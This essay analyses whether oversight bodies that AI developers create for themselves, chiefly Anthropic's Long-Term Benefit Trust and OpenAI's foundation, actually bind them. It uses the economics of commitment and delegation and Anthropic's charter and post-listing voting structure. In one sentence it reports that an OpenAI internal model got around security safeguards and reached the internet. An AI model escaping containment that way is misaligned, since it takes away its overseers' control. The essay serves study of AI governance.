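# Do the oversight bodies that AI developers create for themselves bind them, or only relocate the commitment problem?

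## The promises AI developers make and the bodies meant to hold them to those promises

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have self-created oversight bodies, which are trusts, boards or committees that a company sets up and gives some power over its own conduct. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a trust that elects most of its directors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Committees at these companies and at Google review new models for danger. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a board that rules on which posts may stay up.

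One reason for having these oversight bodies is that AI could badly harm people who have no dealings with the company that built it. Anthropic made this case in 2023, when it first described its trust in detail. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't bargain with a company over the harm it does them, and ordinary company law pushes directors toward the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic designed its trust to correct for that. Critics doubt that a company can create a body that can bind it, and their doubt rests on a problem that economists have studied since the 1970s.

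### The commitment problem

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until its safeguards pass a demanding test. The company benefits immediately, as cautious researchers take jobs there, customers relax, and lawmakers see less need for a law. A year later it finishes such a model. The safeguards need another four months, and a rival will release something similar in two weeks. The company has already gained most of what it could from the promise, and keeping it would now mean losing customers and its lead. Its executives can also tell themselves, perhaps correctly, that the dangerous capability will be on the market either way. Anyone who foresaw this had reason to doubt the promise from the start.

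A commitment problem arises when a party gains from making a promise now but will later gain from breaking it, so others have reason not to believe the promise. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general form in 1977 as the "time consistency problem", and later won a Nobel Prize partly for that work. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on their award gives the example of a government that promises a tax break to companies that invest. Once the companies have built their factories, the government can cancel the break and collect the revenue. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and even if the policymakers want exactly what the citizens want, because their situation has changed since they made the promise though their goals have not.

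Anthropic's safety policy followed a similar course. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, describes how the company loosened this commitment. The first version had a footnote allowing an exception in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but kept its existing safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to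 avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The remaining commitments are conditional. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. These firm commitments cover situations in which waiting would put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage. In harder cases, such as when a careless competitor is two weeks from release, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

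Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change but ended up defending it. They argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly measures or a halt. They also doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer candor to a promise that nobody will keep. But they acknowledge that the change lost the trust of people who had taken the pledge as binding, and that it gave up a way to signal to governments, through a real pause, that the danger was serious. Their defense seems to me a reasonable account of why Anthropic dropped the promise, but in making it they also concede that the promise was not binding anyone very tightly.

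Developers sometimes hold back even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported in late November that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the long first phase of training, for its next model until at least January. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. A month before Anthropic's announcement, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's stock market filing as a sign that it would not slow down alone. The delay proved that prediction wrong, at least for a few weeks. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's recent steps voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time, so for now the people who chose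 the delay can also end it.

### The relocation critique

A common remedy is to hand the decision to someone who does not feel the temptation. Politicians tend to favor lower interest rates than they should, for example, so New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro countries let independent central banks set rates, with a mandate to keep prices stable. An AI developer can try the same remedy by giving power to trustees who own none of its shares.

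According to the relocation critique, creating an oversight body only moves the commitment problem, because the creator can still undo the body. The American economist Bennett McCallum made this argument in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), against a proposal to bind central bankers by contracts with their governments. A government that wants to break its promise of low inflation will also want to break, or not enforce, the contract protecting it. Such contracts, McCallum wrote, do not remove the motive; "they merely relocate it." Similarly, when a developer has a finished model and a rival two weeks from release, anyone at the company who wants to break the promise will want just as much to overrule or dissolve the committee that guards it.

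### Four kinds of body

Anthropic included a first version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in its investment documents in 2021. It gave the trust its present form in 2023, when it amended its charter to issue the trust a special class of stock. The design calls for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They may elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Since April 2026 they may also request an outside review of the company's reports on the risks of its models, and they approve the reviewers. They do not run the company, and Anthropic does not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

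OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, under the nonprofit board's control. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a legal form explained below. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation's equity but can appoint and remove all of its directors.

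Safety committees are closer to the daily work. OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave the committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The membership and powers of these committees vary a good deal, as does how easily a company can change them.

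Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts should stay on Meta's platforms. Meta has agreed to follow those rulings, but on wider policy the board can only make recommendations. Facebook, as the company was then called, announced the idea in 2018 and published a charter in 2019, and the board took its first cases in 2020. The board has no say over how Meta builds AI models, but it is a useful comparison because Meta finances it through a separate trust and it has published years of decisions.

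### Who can tell a company what to do

Anthropic is a Delaware company, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the company. Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the company's business under the board's direction unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*.

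An oversight body usually gets its power by taking over one link in this chain. Anthropic's trustees, for example, cannot dismiss the chief executive, but they can replace directors, who can. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule in the arrangements on who makes the final decision about releasing a dangerous model.

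A company can amend its charter, which is its founding document. Usually the board proposes an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, but a charter may require a supermajority, such as 75%, or give one class of shares a veto. The amendment right is the legal power to change or end the rules that constitute an oversight body. Where those rules are written matters a great deal, because shareholders have to vote on changes to the charter, while the board can often change a company policy alone.

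In a trust, trustees hold property or powers under binding instructions. Most trusts have named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries, so it is less obvious who would take the trustees to court if they neglected that aim.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter makes this balancing duty hard to enforce. Directors do not owe the duty to the people who stand to benefit, and they meet it toward shareholders with any decision that is informed, disinterested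 and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

Few people have standing, the legal right to bring a particular complaint before a court. To enforce the balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares, which is $10 billion of stock at a company worth $500 billion. If the company is listed, they need only 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 greatly increased the number of possible plaintiffs. Only shareholders can bring this suit, so a member of the public who fears the next model cannot. The company must also give its shareholders a progress report every two years, but it need not give the report to anyone else.

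### Five ways to undo a body

Undoing a body covers more than closing it down.

- The company can abolish it. For a committee that exists only by the board's decision, one meeting may be enough.
- It can change the body's powers. Anthropic built in a route for this: sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders can alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.
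- It can replace the members. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman left the board when he returned.
- It can cut off money or information. Trustees with jobs elsewhere learn about a new model largely from the company. Anthropic's policy now requires regular briefings for them, but its board can amend that policy after consulting the trust.
- It can ignore the body, release the model, and wait to see whether anyone with standing sues.

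A body may also fail because its members never use their powers, even if nobody acts against it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, raised this worry about OpenAI with Stokel-Walker. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board and may be swayed by the profits.

A developer that undoes an oversight body it created loses something, such as money, time, staff or reputation, or exposes itself to legal risk. This loss is the reversal cost, and without it the relocation critique would settle the matter. Its size depends partly on whether the body has a constituency, a group with a reason to defend it and some power to do so, such as employees, investors or a regulator. A high reversal cost is not good in itself, because entrenchment makes a rule or body hard to change whether or not it works well. Anthropic gave this as its reason for allowing amendments without the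 trustees' consent, since few people get such a design right on the first try.

### The available evidence

Formal models from economics can show whether the relocation critique follows from its assumptions and how the answer changes if a company loses something by undoing an oversight body. They cannot show how much Anthropic or OpenAI would lose. Legal documents give more direct evidence because they record who may undo what and by which vote, but a legal right may go unused for decades, and companies publish only some of the documents. Aprill complained that the law does not require OpenAI to make very much public.

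In the clearest open confrontation, OpenAI's board used its strongest power by dismissing Altman, and the other side pushed back. This is a single case, and people close to it still disagree about the causes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring, and the result shows what an outsider with legal powers can add. It is less clear how far that applies to a company that was never a charity.

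Working oversight bodies leave records of what they decided and whether the company complied. These records are useful for routine matters, though a committee can get full compliance by never challenging the company. Studies of mission-controlled companies outside AI, such as Danish firms owned by foundations, follow many companies over decades, long enough to see whether the arrangements last. However, few of those companies had to decide within two weeks whether to let a rival get ahead with a dangerous product.

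## What economic models say about handing a promise to someone else

McCallum made the relocation critique about central banks, and the economists who took up his argument mostly used one small model of inflation. In that model, a delegate can protect a promise only if the government would lose enough by overriding the delegate, and the amount required can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

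### A government that promises zero inflation

Suppose a government dislikes inflation but also wants more output and employment than the economy normally produces. Surprise inflation gives it a brief boost. Workers and firms have already agreed on wages, so if prices rise faster than they expected, labor becomes cheap and firms hire. The size of the boost is the gap between actual inflation, π, and the inflation people expected, πᵉ. Each year the government tries to minimize

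Loss = ½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

The first term is the harm from inflation. In the second term, k is the extra output the government would like, so it measures the temptation to inflate. λ is the weight the government puts on output relative to inflation.

With λ = 1 and k = 2, the government's loss is ½ × 2² = 2 if people expect zero inflation and it delivers zero. But once people have signed their wage contracts, the government can cut its loss to ½ + ½ = 1 by choosing inflation of 1, so it gains 1 by breaking the promise.

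People can do this calculation too. For any expected inflation πᵉ, the government's best choice is (πᵉ + 2)/2. If people expect 1, it will choose 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it will choose 1.75. The government delivers what people expected only when they expect 2. Economists call this outcome discretion, because the government makes a new decision each year. In general, inflation under discretion is λk. The loss here is 4, twice what it would be if the government could keep its promise, and there is no boost because nobody is surprised.

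### Adding a delegate

Now suppose the government hands the decision to a delegate who always chooses zero inflation. The government can still override the delegate and set inflation itself, but it then bears a reversal cost, c.

If people expect zero inflation, overriding the delegate cuts the loss from 2 to 1, as before. If they expect 2 and the delegate delivers zero, wages have risen for inflation that never comes, firms lay people off, and the loss is ½ × 4² = 8. Overriding the delegate to deliver the expected 2 cuts that loss to 4. So the government gains more by overriding a delegate people don't trust (4) than one they do (1).

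When c is below 1, the government would override even a trusted delegate, so nobody trusts the delegate. Inflation is 2 and the government also bears c, which leaves it worse off than if it had not delegated. When c is above 4, the government would not override even if everyone expected it to, so people have no reason to expect it and inflation is zero.

When c is between 1 and 4, either outcome can sustain itself. With c = 3, the government has no reason to override a delegate that people trust, and its loss is 2. If people expect an override, the government finds it worthwhile to override, and its loss is 4 + 3 = 7. The delegate and the law are the same in both cases. An oversight body in this range can seem reliable for years and then collapse because people stopped believing in it.

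The required cost also rises quickly with temptation. Doubling k from 2 to 4 quadruples both thresholds, the first from 1 to 4 and the second from 4 to 16.

A government that can choose c, the loss it would suffer from breaking its promise, has some reason to keep it low, since it may later have good reasons to break the promise. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, make this point about governments that promise to hold their currency at a fixed rate. Abandoning a stronger commitment brings a larger loss, which is a key reason why policymakers hold back from making one.

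### McCallum and Jensen against delegation

The model above assumes that c exists. McCallum objects that a government unable to bind itself on inflation has no obvious way to create c either. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* he treats the central bank and the government as a single entity. If that entity has no means of committing itself, dividing it into two offices does not give it one. His best-known example is the gold standard in the United States, which the country had long since abandoned in practice but never formally abolished.

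The other fallacy in the title of McCallum's paper is the belief that a central bank without a binding device will necessarily produce high inflation. He thought such a bank could foresee the results of giving in to the temptation to inflate and choose not to, while still responding to recessions.

The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied that the institution needs to be costly to change only until existing wage contracts expire, and that part of the cost could be a loss of reputation. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, tested this by adding the cost to the model. In his model, the government announces a penalty on the central banker for each point of inflation. People form their expectations, and then the government may change the penalty before the central banker acts. If it does, it bears what Jensen calls a reappointment cost, equal to ½θ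 times the square of the change, where θ measures how much the government dislikes tampering with the institution.

With λ = 1 and k = 2, a penalty of 2 would produce zero inflation. If the parties play only once, Jensen's equations give inflation of 2/(1 + 4θ). At θ = 1, the government announces a penalty of 2.4 and cuts it to 1.6 once people have committed themselves. Inflation is then 0.4, well below the 2 that results when θ = 0. It reaches zero only if θ is infinite, meaning that the government cares only about leaving the institution alone.

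Jensen's more surprising result is that when a government also has a reputation to lose, a delegate that is hard to change weakens its reason to keep people's trust, because losing that trust does less harm. Suppose people trust the government until it cheats, and then spend a year expecting it to give in to temptation. Without a delegate, the government gains 1 now by cheating and loses 2 next year, so it will keep its promise if it gives next year's losses at least half the weight of this year's. With a delegate and θ = 1, it gains only a third by cheating, but next year's loss shrinks even more, to 0.4, because the delegate keeps inflation fairly low even when trust has gone. The government will then keep its promise only if it gives next year a weight of at least 0.83.

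### The case that reappointment costs help

Driffill and Rotondi (2003), in *Delegation of monetary policy*, kept Jensen's cost but let the government announce a harsher penalty than it intends to apply. At θ = 1, the best choice is to announce 2.8 and apply 2. People anticipate the softening and correctly expect zero inflation. Because the cost rises with the square of the change, a government that has already softened the penalty by 0.8 would add sharply to its cost by softening it further. It therefore gains almost nothing by cheating, and will keep its promise even if it gives next year a weight of only one sixth.

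| Arrangement (λ = 1, k = 2, θ = 1) | Gain from cheating now | Loss next year | Minimum weight on next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets inflation itself | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Delegate, penalty of 2 announced and applied | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Delegate, penalty of 2.8 announced, 2 applied | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

In their *Appendix to ‘Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation’*, Driffill and Rotondi derive the general formulas, which are 1/(1 + λ) without a delegate and 1/[(1 + λ)(1 + θ(1 + λ))] with one. The second is always smaller, so delegation helps exactly the governments that are too impatient to rely on reputation alone. The arrangement is odd, though, because the government takes a small loss every year for softening a rule it never meant to apply in full, and it is hard to think of an institution that works this way on purpose. The result refutes the claim that reappointment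 costs can only hurt credibility, but it is weaker evidence about whether any particular central bank is safe.

The earlier paper *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi, 2000) takes what seems a more natural route by giving the central banker a reputation of their own to protect. The banker, who is far-sighted, announces a target of zero inflation and will stick to it whether or not the government changes the penalty. A government that softens the penalty then incurs a loss from the change and gets no extra inflation, so it leaves the penalty alone. In the cases Rotondi considers, θ never has to exceed one half. But the government in this model can only alter the banker's incentives. It can't set inflation itself or install someone more pliable, which is the first thing a frustrated government would try.

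In *Delegation, Time Inconsistency and Sustainable Equilibrium*, Basso (2008) uses a fuller model of the economy, with delegation and reappointment as part of the government's strategy, and finds that the promised policy can survive however impatient the government is. But Basso's method identifies every outcome that could sustain itself, and it doesn't show that a good one will occur.

### Bilbiie and the shape of the cost

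Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, sides with the critics and makes a stronger claim than McCallum, who worried that the government would not enforce a good contract with its central bank. Bilbiie argues that the government would not write such a contract in the first place. In this model, the government takes people's expectations as given when it chooses the penalty, so it sees no benefit in a strict one. It therefore sets the penalty at zero, and inflation is the same as it would be without a delegate. A government that could commit itself to the right penalty could have committed itself to the right inflation rate without a delegate.

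Bilbiie then adds a cost of changing the contract, in two versions. In the first, the government dislikes departing from the ideal penalty and keeps a share θ(1 + λ)/[1 + θ(1 + λ)] of it. With λ = 1, that share is two thirds at θ = 1 and about 95% at θ = 10. In the second, the government dislikes departing from last year's penalty and keeps the same share of last year's penalty each year, so the penalty shrinks toward zero. Even at θ = 10, about half of it is gone after 14 years. Bilbiie concludes that only infinite aversion to changing the contract solves the problem, and that finite costs "merely postpone it."

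This result differs from the simple model's, where any c above 4 was enough, mainly because the cost has a different shape. In the simple model, any override, however small, carries the same fixed cost. In Bilbiie's model, as in Jensen's, the cost depends on the square of the change, so a very small change carries almost no cost and the government always makes one. In the first version, θ also doesn't have to be infinite to remove most of the inflation. At θ = 10, inflation is about 0.1 instead of 2.

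The second version seems to me more worrying for AI developers, because companies can revise their policies a little at a time. Anthropic loosened its pause commitment this way before dropping it. A fixed obstacle, such as having to win a shareholder vote before making any change, protects against this much better than an obstacle that grows with the size of the change.

### Where the cost comes from

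Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, try to answer McCallum's question about what creates the cost, which the work above leaves open. They drop the assumption that a government acts as one person. Political institutions can make renegotiating with the central bank slow, reduce what anyone gains from it, or prevent it altogether. They argue that Western democracies can therefore delegate credibly, and they offer the European Central Bank as an example. A treaty protects its independence, and changing the treaty requires the agreement of every member state, so a finance minister who wanted slightly higher inflation before an election would have to persuade other governments that have their own elections to consider.

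*How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008) summarizes two studies that found delegation more credible when a change needs the consent of several parties who want different things. The economist Adam Posen argued in 1995 that a central bank's legal independence was not enough without a constituency, a coalition in society that wanted to protect it. He thought the financial community usually played this part. Other economists disputed his data.

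Perino's own model is closer to McCallum's view. In it, the government can protect a specific policy or a delegate by the same means. It incurs a cost to write either into law and the same cost again to repeal it. As McCallum said, the delegate adds nothing if the best policy is known in advance. If it isn't, a delegate can adjust to events that no law could list, so a government that delegates is willing to bear a higher cost for stronger protection. Nobody in 2023 could have written down which AI models would be too dangerous to release in 2026, so this is a decent argument for a safety committee over a fixed rule, but it depends on the committee members not being tempted themselves.

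The history of central banks supports both sides. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) finds that greater independence affects inflation much more in the long run than in the short run, as one would expect if people take years to believe in an institution. But legal independence can be taken away, and *Central bank independence in Latin America* (2022) counts 13 clear reversals in the region between 1970 and 2019.

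Governments have also found ways around such laws without repealing them. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to study how governments chose central bank governors. Appointments have become more political since the 1980s, particularly after reforms meant to insulate the banks from politics. Political appointments were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the relocation critique, because governments made more use of appointments when the law closed off another way of influencing the bank.

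### From a government to a company

In a company, the executives and the shareholders who can outvote an oversight body are the equivalent of the government, and the trustees or committee members are the delegate. Cutting corners on safety corresponds to inflation, and k is the business the company could win by doing it. The public is everyone who acts on the promise before finding out whether the company will keep it, such as researchers, customers and lawmakers.

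Rivals belong in this group too, and their distrust can make a promise harder to keep. Suppose a developer promises to pause if its next model proves dangerous. A rival that believes the promise may take its time, but one that expects the developer to break it will hurry its own release, and the developer will then have more to lose by pausing.

Reversing the delegation might prompt staff to resign or require a vote that takes months. Persson and Tabellini's point about timing applies here, because a three-month vote is a serious obstacle for a company whose rival is two weeks from release, even if everyone knows how the vote will go. Who bears the loss also matters, since a lawsuit that costs the company $50 million does little to deter an executive who expects to gain more than that personally from the release.

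Rotondi describes two papers in which delegation works because people can see the terms on which the government delegated, even though they can't fully observe what the policymaker does. Similarly, outsiders can't check most safety tests at AI developers, but they might notice if a company fired its trustees. Jensen objected that the delegation models' results depend on the assumption that nobody can change the terms in secret. Other critics pointed out that a government could secretly compensate a central banker for cooperating. A company could do the same with a trustee.

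The biggest difficulty for an AI developer is probably growth. Suppose a company sets up an oversight body with a reversal cost of 10 when breaking its promise would gain it 4. If the gain doubles every year, it reaches 16 in year 2, and the body fails even if nobody has weakened it. A reversal cost of 100 would delay the failure by only three years, to year 5. These numbers are illustrative, but a gain that keeps doubling will eventually exceed any fixed cost. For the body to last, the reversal cost has to grow with the company, as it might if it consists of losing staff whose work becomes more valuable as the company grows.

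### Where the comparison breaks down

Perino notes that governments are harder to hold to their promises than private parties, because no higher authority can force them. McCallum could treat the central bank and the government as one entity because no authority stood above them. Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to the law, so a court can order either company to follow its own charter. This is an advantage over the central bank case, but a limited one. Someone with standing has to sue, and if the charter lets shareholders change the rules by a certain vote, the court will enforce that provision too.

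In the model, the government wants to be bound before people sign their contracts and free afterward. A founder who cares about safety may want to be bound at both times, and may mainly fear what other people will do, such as later investors or a successor. A body set up to restrain those people does more than relocate the problem, because the founder who creates it is not the one who will want to undo it. This also answers Bilbiie's question of why anyone able to commit to a delegate would not simply commit to the policy. A founder who controls the company today can choose its policy now, but may not be there to choose it in five years.

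In *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, written when he was governor of the Bank of England, King (2004) argued that today's decision-makers cannot commit their successors to a monetary strategy. He also argued that it would be undesirable if they could, because their successors will know things that nobody knows now. This objection to binding successors applies at least as strongly to AI.

The comparison between a government and a developer is weakest when it comes to the public. A government's loss falls from 4 to 2 when people believe its promise, entirely because their expectations change. But a developer loses nothing when people who have no dealings with it distrust its promise, even if a dangerous model could hurt them most. So a developer has a commercial reason to make its oversight body hard to undo only to the extent that someone it needs, such as a researcher or a large customer,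 would otherwise stay away. A customer may care much more about whether the model stays available than about whether a stranger could use it to make a weapon.

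## What the legal documents allow at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's lawyers tried to use legal documents to make the Long-Term Benefit Trust hard to undo. Anyone who wants to undo it has to win certain votes, so its strength depends on how hard those votes are to win. That difficulty has changed since 2023 because Anthropic has amended its charter several times, most recently for its stock market listing in November 2026.

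The two most important documents are the charter and the trust agreement. The charter creates the trust's special stock, which carries the right to elect directors, and anyone can get a copy from the state of Delaware. The trust agreement sets the rules for the trustees. Nothing requires the trust to make this agreement public, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Loops is a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong who has compared several versions of the charter.

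### The 2023 design

The trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock, called Class T, that has almost no financial value. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describe its terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company wanted a slow start partly so it could correct mistakes, and partly because it thought young companies often work best without too many people to consult.

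The charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trust can't veto these steps, but the notice gives it time to act through its directors.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They may ask the company for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or when a request would clearly take far more effort than it is worth.

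The trust has no named beneficiaries to enforce it, so the trust agreement gives the right of enforcement to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These are mostly the parties the trust is supposed to restrain. They would have much more reason to sue trustees who interfered too much in the business than trustees who did nothing.

Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the trust in any important respect. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. The drafters presumably set this limit because the trustees could otherwise have rewritten their own powers with directors they had picked. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees. The same rules cover the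 trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company, so nobody can get around them by amending a different document.

### The dispute over the stockholders' override

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected to the stockholders' right to act alone. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, though the details were unclear. He added that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Yet the company mostly cited the trust as a reason to believe Anthropic would put safety ahead of profit, and only sometimes stressed that the trust was an experiment.

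Stein-Perlman later got the charter from Delaware and, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quoted a clause that sets two alternative thresholds for a change. The first requires agreement from three groups: the founders, voting their common stock; the holders of at least half of the Series A preferred stock, which dates from an early funding round; and the holders of 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock. Any of the three can block a change under this threshold. The second requires 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's own stock, so any group with more than 15% of those votes can block a change under it.

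He doubted that this was the override Anthropic had described in public, and allowed that Anthropic might have meant the trust agreement instead. If it was the override, he thought the description odd and misleading. Loops came to a similar view after reading the charter of September 2026. That charter has a clause for converting Class T stock into ordinary stock, but using it requires the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. Loops found nothing else in the charter that would let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the means of dismantling it had to be in the trust agreement. The 85% figure therefore suggests the sort of majority Anthropic's lawyers had in mind, but it may never have been the threshold for ending the trust.

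Morley and colleagues defend the override as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time, as the company gains experience with the trust and its technology becomes more powerful. They describe the arrangement as a modest experiment. As Anthropic's counsel, they knew the documents well but had little reason to criticize them.

I find the defense reasonable, because five people who choose their own successors could go badly wrong, and somebody should be able to stop them. But stockholders all gain when the company makes more money, and requiring a bigger supermajority for the override does little to offset that shared interest. If the trust blocked a very profitable release, 85% of the votes might not be much harder to collect than 60%, because the decision would hurt nearly everyone voting. The three-group threshold comes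 closer to requiring consent from parties who want different things, as in the studies Perino summarized, but only if the founders or the early investors care about something other than the share price.

The money at stake has also grown. Anthropic was worth a little over $40 billion in late 2024, according to figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, and by the time of its listing it expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

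### A board majority that lasted less than seven weeks

One of the milestones in the charter was a fundraising total of $6 billion, counted from the date Anthropic's board determined that the company had reached it. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, but directors elected by the trust did not become a majority until April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston puts the deadline for a majority at September 2027, so by his reckoning the trust met it with more than a year to spare.

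Then in May Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned. By October 7 the trust had still not replaced him, and loops thought it should "really get on filling that vacant seat." The trust had the right to elect four of seven directors, but the vacancy left the board with three directors it had elected and three it had not.

Under the September charter, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the directors the trust does not elect. If the board had split 3–3 over whether to release a model, with the trust's directors opposed, Amodei's tie-breaking vote would have approved the release. If the board had split the same way on a motion to dismiss Amodei, his conflict of interest would have prevented him from breaking the tie, but the motion would still have failed because three votes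 out of six are not a majority.

Anthropic replaced this charter when it listed, and the new one may not include the tie-break. Either way, the vacancy leaves the trust's side with three of six directors, so it needs at least one vote from the other side to do anything.

Earlier charters left a similar gap. For certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement, they required approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. Three trust directors on a board of five would have made up 60%, just short of the threshold.

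### What the listing changed

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its founders, as The Information first reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, set out the resulting division of voting rights. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept that division a week later, as did the final version in November, which Zinner (2026) describes in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

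Anthropic has five classes of stock. The public buys Class A, with one vote per share. Class N has the same financial rights but generally no vote, and business partners hold most of it. The other three classes exist only to allocate power. The trust holds Class T, which Anthropic merged from 1,000 shares into one in September without changing the trust's powers. The founders hold Class F, also a single share, which keeps them at 50.1% of the general vote however many Class A shares the company issues. Other employees hold Class E, which carries a vote only on limited matters.

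The listing also changed who elects the board.

| Seats | Elected by, before the listing | Elected by, since the listing | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | General vote, in which the founders have 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Preferred shareholders | General vote, in which the founders have 50.1% | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

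The founders can now fill the board seat that used to belong to outside investors. The trust kept its four seats, although Zinner notes that filling one of them requires additional approval. The trust can therefore fill three of the seven seats on its own.

The founders hold their share through the Founder LLC, whose seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the members decides how to vote that share. Any four founders therefore control 50.1% of the general vote, and the Amodei siblings, who are the chief executive and the president, need only two of the other five to form a majority.

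The number of founders needed to direct the share falls as founders leave. With six founders it still takes four, with five or four it takes three, and with three it takes two, so two people could one day direct a majority of the company's votes. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect lets the other shareholders decide.

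The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the company has roughly 17 billion shares, at least a third of which are nonvoting Class N shares held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund. The founders would then hold around 15% of Class A and, together with Class F, about 57% of all general votes. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so won't reduce the 50.1% of votes they hold through Class F.

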